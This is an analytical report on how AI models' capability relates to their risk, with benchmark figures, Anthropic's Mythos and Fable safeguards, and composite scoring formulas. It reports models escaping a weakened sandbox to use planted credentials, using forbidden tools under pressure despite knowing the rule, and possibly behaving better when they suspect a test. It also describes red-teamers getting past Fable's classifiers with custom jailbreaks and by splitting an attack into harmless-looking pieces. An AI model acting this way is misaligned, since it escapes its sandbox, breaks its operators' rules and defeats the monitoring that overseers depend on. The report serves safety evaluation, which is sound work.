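The two Llama models are the closest match. Meta developed both, they have the same number of parameters, and Shanghai AI Lab found the newer one slightly ahead on most of its tests. But Wang and colleagues ran each model only once, and the developers themselves reported the GPQA scores used in this comparison.

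OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash perform similarly only on some skills. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, they were almost level on general knowledge (81.5% and 80.9%) and similar on maths, but o4-mini was far ahead on GAIA, a test of how well models work as agents (61.2% and 36.4%). The lab used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may differ from the version in *PropensityBench*.

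The DeepSeek comparison is the loosest, because the capability match and the risk gap involve different models. CAISI found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 for 35% less money, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. But the 94% figure is for another DeepSeek model, R1-0528, and the 8% figure is for the American reference models as a group. GPT-5 mini's own rate may be higher than 8%. CAISI called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so V3.1's rate was probably no lower than 94%.

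Whether two models are close in capability also depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's later V4 model was competitive with leading American models on the benchmarks in the company's own report. CAISI found it weaker on some tests that the report left out, including PortBench, a non-public test of translating programs into other programming languages.

Chinese models of similar capability can also differ in risk. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on all seven of CAISI's software, science and maths benchmarks. Yet GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, and it answered sensitive biology questions less often than they did, though still far more often than the American models.

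### Successive versions

Comparing a model with its successors keeps the developer the same, though much else can change. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox.

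| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside resources |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |

The rate fell by a factor of more than 12 in two updates, while the models became more capable. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer who works on Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, yet the two models left the sandbox about equally often.

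With this many scenarios, the standard error is at most about 1.2 points, so chance can't explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Evaluation awareness might explain part of the fall. The 5.2 models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 stayed in the sandbox partly because it suspected a test, the true improvement is smaller than it looks.

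In a test of personal advice, safety improved much less than ability did. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages as if from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice, such as a student in the United States who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, and gave them to 15 models. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The paper uses "capability" in a sense taken from the economist Amartya Sen, to mean whether the person could actually follow the advice, which is only a rough sign of the model's own ability.

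Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability (3.63 against 2.92) but slightly lower on how safe its advice was to follow (2.86 against 2.95). GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both capability (4.17 against 2.75) and safety (3.08 against 2.59). Most of that safety gain came from a lower risk of physical harm. The risk of social harm, such as punishment by a family or employer, fell much less.

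These results show that better advice isn't necessarily much safer, but they don't show wide safety gaps between equally capable models. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar overall scores for advice quality, and their safety scores were all between 2.80 and 2.95. The four weakest models had the lowest safety scores, at about 2.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which ranked 18 models on 20 aspects of safety, found that safety did not improve steadily from one version of a model family to the next. It also found that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which belong to the same generation, had different strengths and weaknesses.

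### Where the gaps come from

Safety training is the most likely reason for the gap between the two Llama models. They have the same number of parameters, and Shanghai AI Lab describes Llama 3.3 as using advanced post-training techniques (training done after a model's initial learning from text). Meta may have changed other things too, so this comparison doesn't prove that safety training caused the gap.

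Wang and colleagues compared models from seven developers. They adjusted each model's safety rank for its scores on two knowledge tests, then measured how much of the remaining variation was associated with the developer. The share was about a third for blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and more than half for resistance to jailbreaks. Some developers had only three or four models in the comparison, and the knowledge tests may have missed differences in how well the models act as agents. Still, the result is what one would expect if developers' training choices mattered a great deal.

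**Learned propensities** may appear only under certain conditions. In *PropensityBench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 3.7% and 3.6% of tasks without pressure, and in 77.8% and 12.2% under pressure. A tester who measured only the rates without pressure would have considered the two models equally safe. The models used the tool even though they knew the rule. When the researchers asked the 12 models directly, they said in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use it.

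**Hazardous skills** can differ between models with the same average ability. CAISI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, θ, by assuming that a model's chance of solving a task of difficulty δ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

Under this formula, two models with the same θ have the same chance of success on every task, including dangerous ones. Real models don't fit it exactly. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.4% and 90.9% on GPQA Diamond. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, they scored 21.4% and 38.1%. CAISI therefore also calculates a separate score for cyber skills. GLM-5.2 resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the overall score and Claude Opus 4.6 on the cyber score.

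The average score on a single hazardous benchmark can also obscure whether a model reached the most serious step. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench for reaching about a third of the possible milestones. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious one, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 for the best models.

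**Safeguards and access** change a model's risk without changing what it can do. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable show the effect of safeguards most clearly because they share the same weights. CAISI tested the American models as the public uses them, with any filters their developers had added, and GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as people would run it on their own computers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it didn't refuse any of ten long tasks that involved building an attack. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who downloads it can train away its refusals.

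Rare failures can dominate a model's risk while barely affecting its average score. A model that causes harm of severity 1 in 5% of tasks has a risk of 0.05. A model that causes harm of severity 1,000 in 0.1% of tasks fails 50 times less often, but its risk is 1, which is 20 times as high. A test with 500 independent tasks would miss the severe failure about 61% of the time.

Averages also hide large differences between subjects and between kinds of task. In *PropensityBench*, o4-mini's score of 15.8% combines 4.3% in biology with 31.3% in cybersecurity. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and images. GPT-5 produced harmful output in 5.5% of tests when it answered in words about an image, and in 34.8% when it combined several images into a new one. Gemini 2.5 did worse on all seven kinds of task. It was about six times as likely as GPT-5 to produce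 harmful text from a text request, but only 1.7 times as likely to produce a harmful picture.

### Noise, weakness and the choice of test

Safety scores are imperfect, and some of the gaps between models may come from the tests or from chance. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between safety on AgentHarm and skill at recognising harmless behaviour by other agents. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. This is a good reason to distrust patterns based on a handful of models, including the correlation of 0.10 in *PropensityBench*.

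Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two Llama models. They scored 22% and 61% on 44 tasks, a gap of 39 points, and the standard error of the difference is at most about 10 points if the results are independent. This calculation accounts for the chance selection of tasks but not for variation between runs, which can't be measured from a single run.

A flawed scoring rule can mislead however many models or tasks a tester uses. In R-Judge, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which rewards a model for catching unsafe records and for being right when it labels a record unsafe. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe gets

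$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

A model can also appear safe because it is weak. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. In the *UniSAFE* tests, the open model Show-o produced no harmful answers to questions about images. Its average risk score was 1.00, where a refusal scored 0 and a harmless answer scored 1, which suggests that it almost never refused and couldn't give a harmful answer. Iranmanesh and colleagues noticed that the weakest models in their test often said less, and a short, generic answer is less likely to recommend something dangerous.

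*SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports figures that help to separate caution from inability to do the task. DeepSeek V3 caused harm in 72.4% of tests and the newer V3.2 in 79.6%, but V3 failed to find any workable way of doing the task in 26.1% of tests and V3.2 in only 13.8%. If harm and this kind of failure never occurred in the same test, V3 caused harm in 98% of the tests it was able to carry out and V3.2 in 92%. By that measure V3.2 was slightly more careful, and it caused harm more often overall because it was able to carry out more of the tests.

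*HarmProfile* (2026) also supports the view that risk follows capability. More capable models produced more harmful content, on a wider range of subjects. But the models differed greatly in which categories of harm their risks were concentrated in.

Of the three pairs in the table, weakness best explains part of the gap between the Llama models. Llama 3.3 is slightly more capable than Llama 3.1 and may finish more of the harmful tasks it starts, but a few points of extra ability are unlikely to nearly triple the harmful work it completes. Weakness can't explain why o4-mini did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, because o4-mini is the stronger agent and the forbidden tool takes no skill to use.

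The choice of test is a more serious problem, because it can change which model looks safer. Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral Large scored similarly on GPQA, at 46.9% and 44.0%. On AgentHarm, Nova Pro completed 25% of the harmful work and Mistral Large 76%, so Nova Pro looks much safer. But on InjecAgent, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, attacks succeeded against Nova Pro in 40% of the valid tests and against Mistral Large in 19%. A developer worried about malicious users would choose Nova Pro, and one whose agent reads strangers' emails would choose Mistral Large. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk and found similar unevenness, with no model the safest on more than two of them.

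Small details of a test can matter as much as its subject. *PropensityBench* repeated its experiment after giving the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names. For example, a tool named for forcing higher access privileges was renamed to suggest that it only enabled "direct log access". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it and described the damage. The failure rate of o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 68.0% to 74.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate was then about 1.3 times that of o4-mini, down from 4.3 times.

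## One model with two sets of safeguards: Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Claude Mythos and Claude Fable have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. Comparing them is therefore closer to a controlled experiment than comparing two companies' models, whose risks may also differ because of training data, size or many other things. Anthropic released version 5 of both in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November, so there are three pairs to compare.

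### Which requests Fable blocks

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 lists new classifiers for four subjects. The cybersecurity classifiers cover attacks on software and the steps around them, such as moving from one computer to another inside a network. The biology and chemistry classifiers were much broader. Anthropic said at launch that it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so it sent most requests on these subjects to a weaker model. Another classifier targets distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. The last covers work on building leading language models, such as designing chips for them.

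Anthropic first built that last safeguard to change the model's capabilities while the model was running, without blocking anything. By 11 June, two days after the launch, the company had replaced it with an ordinary classifier. This matters for measurement because a tester can count blocked requests but would struggle to notice a model doing worse on certain subjects if its answers still carried the same model name.

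The cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks because it considers these the main route to large-scale abuse.

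When Fable 5 blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. In the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, the request fails and the software gets a reason for the refusal. Developers can turn on an automatic fallback or write their own. This difference matters for long jobs. *fable5 classifier fpr*, a small outside test of 120 exam questions, reports that Fable 5 blocked a question about how quickly muscles rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. The block appeared as an error in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and according to the write-up, one such error can halt a job shared among several agents. Other testers found that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, so the behaviour may depend on the settings or the date.

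The name "Mythos" also covers more than one set of safeguards. Version 5 went first to partners in Project Glasswing, which defend critical software, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones still on. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that version 5.1 also went only to vetted partners in fields like these. But Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, which scans companies' code for flaws and is open to all Anthropic's enterprise customers. Many companies can therefore benefit from some of the model's skill at finding flaws, though they can't instruct it directly. For version 5.2, organisations apply through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

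### Capability with the safeguards lifted and in place

Anthropic ran both versions on several general tests. The last column of this table gives the score of an Opus model from the same period, which Fable can fall back to. The comparison is Opus 4.8 for version 5 and Opus 5 for version 5.1.

| Version and test | Mythos | Fable | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, SWE-bench Pro (larger programming problems) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
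| 5, SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| 5, OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% |

On ordinary programming and office work, the safeguards cost almost nothing. To see where the larger gaps come from, let q be the share of tasks that the classifiers block, m the share of those tasks that Mythos would have completed, and o the share that the fallback model completes. If the two versions do equally well on everything else, then

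$$C_{\text{Mythos}} - C_{\text{Fable}} = q\,(m - o)$$

Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs and scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, so m − o is about 18 points. That is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the whole test. The classifiers may have caught the tasks on which Opus is weakest, or a model that takes over halfway through a task may do worse than one that starts it. Chance is another possible explanation. If the blocked tasks had been typical, Fable 5 would have scored about 1.1 points below Mythos 5. The other 2.6 points could be chance, since the standard error of the 3.7-point gap is about 2.3 points if the runs are independent.

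The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is about twice its standard error and more likely to be real. This newer test contains more computational biology and AI hardware work, which Fable's classifiers monitor. Fable 5.1 kept only about 40% of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5. The previous versions scored 45% and 42% on the same test.

Biologists lost more capability to the safeguards than programmers did. Most of a biologist's requests to Fable 5 would have gone to Opus, and on the hard problems in BioMysteryBench, Opus 4.8 scored 40% while Mythos 5 scored 46.1%. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells of viruses that carry gene therapies, and the method was accurate for 28 of 34 shells. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research, so a gene-therapy researcher without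 special access would probably have got help from an older Opus model instead.

While training version 5.2, Anthropic also held back gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that performance in those areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic found no effect on related skills such as coding. Because this constraint is in the weights, it limits Mythos as much as Fable, so comparing the two can't reveal it.

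### Hacking tests

The largest differences are in cybersecurity, where Anthropic published no separate scores for Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers flagged hacking tests so consistently, including 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, that Anthropic considered the model's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. The table therefore uses Opus 4.8's scores for Fable 5.

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
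|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crash a program without any hint of where its flaws are | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Go further and write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Reach milestones towards a complete attack | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into a working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models perform similarly at finding and reproducing flaws, but Mythos 5 is ten times as likely to build a working attack on the Firefox code. The classifiers therefore remove most help at the attack-building stage, where the stronger model adds the most.

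Treating Fable as equivalent to Opus is an approximation. On ExploitBench, the classifiers took an average of 27 out of a possible 300 turns to flag a run, so Fable did some of the work before being stopped. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 in a mode that blocks requests without passing them on, and Fable made no progress on the hacking tasks. The testers in that experiment did not try to evade the safeguards.

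Mythos 5.1 built a working attack in 98.0% of the Firefox runs, and Opus 5 did so in 52.4%. Fable 5.1 still passed hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 was available, so the public's access to this skill stayed at about the June level while the underlying model improved.

Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, which mostly helps defenders because they have the source code. It kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Allowing source code searches probably gave the public little new ability to find flaws, since anyone could already use Opus 5 for this work. Opus 5 found some kind of crash in 79.4% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, about the same as Mythos 5.1 (78.7%).

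By version 5.2, the restricted model's lead over Anthropic's ordinary models was less clear. Mythos 5.2 was better than Opus 5.5 at rediscovering known flaws, but Mediasat notes that the two were roughly level on Anthropic's other evaluations.

### How outside testers scored Fable

Anyone could test Fable 5, but the result depended on what the tester did with blocked answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes three groups that handled them differently.

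Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model and 3.5% above Opus 4.8. The score includes answers from the fallback model, Opus, which handled about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 9% of the questions, but the model still scored 53%, the highest recorded at the time.

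Vals AI published its results both ways.

| Vals AI test | Fallback answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index hardly changed, because few of its tasks cover the blocked subjects. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The gap between its GPQA scores with and without the fallback to Opus is the share of questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then got right, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 38% of the test. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own run. Compared with that score, someone using Fable in an app that falls back automatically lost about one point, while a business whose software received only refusals lost about 39.

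On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, close to GPT-5.5 (23.8%) and well ahead of Opus 4.8 (15.8%). Where Opus took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5, so the safeguards widened Fable's small deficit but didn't change the ranking. The testers reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which would give a combined rate of about 21% rather than 22.0%, so the published numbers probably cover slightly different sets of tasks.

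When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic kept all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to send its private questions under those terms. By version 5.2, eligible customers could use the models without Anthropic keeping their data.

### What the safeguards did to risk

Tests of Fable's resistance to attack gave mixed results. An outside partner of Anthropic sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about hacking, some with one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote their own jailbreak and got answers to such requests within hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's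 to exploit a flaw in Firefox, and needed five days to adapt its method to the final safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once and is worse than a jailbreak for a single task because an attacker could use it at scale.

Trajectory Labs spent another 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The testers found no way to get a complete working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions they split a task into harmless-looking pieces, such as a fix for a flaw and a test that the fix works. Four of these sessions produced a working attack with help from a weaker model. In three of the four, the weaker model assembled the attack from material Fable had supplied. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. If so, Fable added little, but checking this would require giving the weaker model the same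 tasks without Fable's material.

Outside the subjects the classifiers cover, the safeguards made no measurable difference. Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 3.06% of harmful requests in 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and Mythos 5 to 2.91%, each with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The system instructions in Anthropic's consumer app cut Fable 5's rate to 1.49%.

Fallbacks can even make a system slightly worse behaved. Anthropic had an AI investigator put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 through about 720 simulated scenarios each, looking for misbehaviour and willingness to help with misuse. Fable did slightly worse on several measures. Anthropic's explanation is that after a fallback the conversation continues with a less aligned model, whose behaviour then counts towards Fable's score. If the classifiers hand over a share q of conversations, and p is the rate of bad behaviour, then roughly

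$$p_{\text{Fable}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{Mythos}} + q\,p_{\text{fallback}}$$

Suppose Mythos misbehaves in 2% of conversations, the weaker fallback model misbehaves in 4%, and half of all conversations fall back. Fable's rate is then 3%. But if each instance of the fallback model's misbehaviour does only a tenth as much damage, Fable's expected harm is 40% lower than Mythos's. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own results, saying that at scores this low the test mostly measures whether a model is willing to give slight help, and that the fallback model's help is less useful to a criminal.

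In this test, biology and AI research requests fell back to Opus 5, which had scored slightly better than Mythos 5.1 on overall misbehaviour. So the less aligned model is probably Opus 4.8, which took over the hacking requests.

Mythos 5.1 kept all its classifiers except the cybersecurity ones. When a remaining classifier fired, it blocked the model without switching to another. Blocking gives a model less opportunity to misbehave, so it may also account for some of Mythos's advantage. Mythos did slightly worse on only one measure, helping with forbidden hacking, and Anthropic attributes the difference to Mythos's lack of cybersecurity classifiers.

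An earlier test ran about 440 investigations designed to draw out misuse on each of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall, even though more than half of its conversations fell back to Opus 4.8. A system that falls back to a weaker model can therefore be safer than that model alone.

### False alarms from version 5 to version 5.2

How often Fable 5 falls back depends heavily on what people ask it.

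| Where someone counted | Share that triggered a block or fallback |
|---|---|
| Customers' sessions, early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis index, tasks | About 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, runs | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks | About 35% |
| Simulated attempts at misuse, conversations | Over 50% |
| ExploitBench, runs | 99.3% |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks. The figure for customers' sessions comes closest, since most customers are harmless, but one session can contain many requests. If a typical session had ten independent requests, a 5% chance of at least one block per session would mean that about 0.5% of requests were blocked.

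Anthropic admitted at launch that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner. It updated the biology safeguards before version 5.1, which substantially reduced false positives, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Version 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards but blocked far less defensive security work, such as patching known flaws. It still blocked more than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model that was better at hacking. Part of the improvement came from Anthropic's decision to allow searching source code for flaws, which turned previously correct blocks on that work into errors to remove.

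Version 5.2 brought a larger drop in blocks. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer than with 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, about three quarters of version 5.1's blocks must have been in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

A fall in blocks shows very little about whether the safeguards still stop attackers. Suppose version 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and version 5.2 blocks 450. Those 450 could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them, so the total can't confirm Anthropic's claim that the new safeguards are as robust as the old. The total also depends on what people ask, and customers who kept running into blocks may have taken that work elsewhere.

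Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wanted Anthropic to reduce the share of sessions containing a block from 5% to 1%, and then to 0.1%. If the share was still 5% in version 5.1 and then fell by the same proportion as the total number of blocks, it would now be a little over 2%.

### What the pair shows about the three views

Comparing Mythos with Fable gives a clear measurement of the capability lost by lowering risk. The loss was 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and, in the blocked subjects, the whole difference between Mythos and Opus. The classifiers don't change the model's weights, so they caused nothing like the collapse in maths scores seen after refusal training. Much of the loss in version 5 also seems to have been avoidable, if Anthropic is right that it has reduced the blocks without losing robustness.

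Mowshowitz disputes using Mythos as the baseline for Fable. He argues that Anthropic would not have released Mythos to the public without safeguards, so the practical alternative was Opus for every request. Anthropic had kept the earlier Mythos Preview from the public until it had stronger safeguards. Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, so for most people the safeguards increased the capability they could use.

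The view that risk follows capability holds for the weights, but only weakly for what the public gets. The Firefox test shows how the two are connected. Suppose an attacker gets past Fable's classifiers 5% of the time, which is roughly what Anthropic's automated attacker managed on simple tasks, and gets Opus 4.8's help otherwise. The chance of a working attack is then

$$0.05 \times 88.4\% + 0.95 \times 8.8\% \approx 12.8\%$$

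If the weights improve to Mythos 5.1's 98.0%, the chance rises only to about 13.3%. While the safeguards hold, each extra percentage point of capability adds 0.05 points of risk, and most of the remaining risk comes from the fallback model. If someone steals the weights, the classifiers no longer apply and the chance rises to 98%.

Mythos and Fable support the view that equally capable models can differ widely in risk, since Mythos is about ten times as useful as Fable for building an attack on Firefox. Safeguards explain this gap entirely. The pair offers no evidence about learned propensities because both versions share them. Their nearly equal rates of harmful answers to ordinary requests reflect these shared propensities.

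It is also unclear which version is more dangerous in use. In terms of the risk formula, Fable's filter lowers the chance that a dangerous answer gets through, while Mythos's restricted access lowers the chance that someone with bad intentions can ask. Fable gives anyone weaker help with hacking, whereas Mythos gives strong help to a few vetted organisations. Comparing them would require knowing how often vetted users, or thieves using their accounts, misuse Mythos.

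Almost every figure for Mythos comes from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of early copies of Mythos 5, and several outside groups tested the model behind version 5.2 before its release, but the companies that publish rankings couldn't test Mythos 5. In the formula for the capability gap, they can measure how often Fable blocks a task (q) and how well Opus does on it (o), but not how often Mythos succeeds on the blocked tasks (m). Without m, they can't check how much capability legitimate users lose to the safeguards on those tasks, or how much an attacker would gain by getting past them.

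## Combining capability and risk in one score

Claude Mythos is better at hacking than Claude Fable, but Fable gives criminals less help with it, so neither model is better on both measures. Ranking them overall requires deciding how much capability makes up for how much risk. A composite score combines several results into one number, using a formula that applies the same trade-off to every model.

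Building a composite score involves choosing its components, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. If one model dominates another, any sensible formula ranks the dominant model at least as high. The choice of formula matters for models on the Pareto frontier, where it can determine which one ranks first.

### Choosing the parts

Skill at biology or coding improves a model's place in a ranking of products, but in an index of danger it makes a poorly guarded model score worse. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, uses capability in the second way. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* defines Concordia AI's *Risk Pareto Frontier* as the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. These models lie towards the top right of the capability–risk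 plane, where capability and risk are both high, and most of them are reasoning models.

The Center for AI Safety's AI Dashboard scores capability and risk in separate indexes. Its Risk Index, described in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, is the average of six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The tests cover help with hazardous biology, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence on hard academic questions, lying under pressure, deception in text-based scenarios and harmful actions in text adventure games. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Risk Index score, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the capability rankings but came ninth on the Risk Index.

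Each of the six tests counts for one sixth of the Risk Index. A model's score therefore improves by 5 points if the model becomes 30 points less overconfident about academic questions or 30 points less helpful with hazardous biology, though few people would consider these changes equally important.

A composite score depends on the conditions of its tests as well as on what they measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on a safety benchmark in normal use, and that every model tested did worse under jailbreaks. A composite built only from the normal-use results would make all of them look safer than one that included the jailbreak results. The same report found that training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A developer can therefore raise a composite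 that includes only safety while the model's fairness or privacy declines.

An author can also count the same thing twice. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 12 models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. For readers who want one number, Pal combines four results:

- the attack success rate on the wrapped requests
- the share of confused replies, which neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply
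- the rise in the attack success rate from the plain requests to the wrapped ones
- the gap between the success rate for cybercrime and the rate for requests related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

The attack success rate and its rise over the success rate for plain requests have a correlation of 0.996. Most plain requests fail, so the rise is nearly the same as the final rate. Pal points out that the composite therefore counts attack success twice, which gives it half of the total weight instead of a third.

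The gap between subjects causes a different problem, because a model that is equally unsafe on every subject does well on it. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, complied with 30.4% of the wrapped cybercrime requests and 27.3% of the weapons-related ones, while DeepSeek-V3 complied with 14.8% and 6.3%. Phi-3.5-mini scores better on this part of the composite, although DeepSeek-V3 was much safer on both subjects. Pal offers the composite only as a description of each model's profile.

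### What each formula lets a model make up for

Suppose that capability, C, and safety, S, are both scores out of 100, where safety is 100 minus risk. Model X scores 95 for capability and 40 for safety, and model Y scores 66 for both. The simplest composite is the arithmetic mean:

$$A = \frac{C + S}{2}$$

The geometric mean multiplies the parts instead of adding them:

$$G = \sqrt{C \times S}$$

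Another approach is to measure how far a model is from the ideal point, which has 100 for both parts. A shorter distance is better:

$$D = \sqrt{(100-C)^2 + (100-S)^2}$$

An author can also set minimum floors, f_C for capability and f_S for safety. A model qualifies only if

$$C \ge f_C \quad \text{and} \quad S \ge f_S,$$

and any of the other formulas can then rank the models that qualify. The last column of this table shows how safe X would have to be, at its present capability, to catch up with Y.

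| Rule | X (95, 40) | Y (66, 66) | First | Safety X needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67.5 | 66 | X | 37 |
| Geometric mean | 61.6 | 66 | Y | 45.9 |
| Distance to (100, 100) | 60.2 | 48.1 | Y | 52.2 |
| Floors of 50, then arithmetic mean | Doesn't qualify | 66 | Y | 50 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in capability always offsets a one-point loss in safety. X leads by 29 points on capability and trails by 26 on safety, so X has the higher mean.

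The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so a model whose safety score halves must double its capability score to keep the same combined score. At X's position, replacing one lost point of safety takes about 2.4 points of capability. If either score is zero, the combined score is zero.

The distance formula squares each shortfall, which gives the larger one more weight. X is 5 points short on capability and 60 short on safety, so a small change in safety affects the distance 12 times as much as an equal change in capability. X can gain at most 5 more points of capability, which would do little to offset its safety shortfall.

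With floors, a high score on one measure cannot make up for a score below the minimum on another. The ranking of the models that qualify depends on the formula used. If X raised its safety score to 50, it would qualify with an arithmetic mean of 72.5 and rank well above Y.

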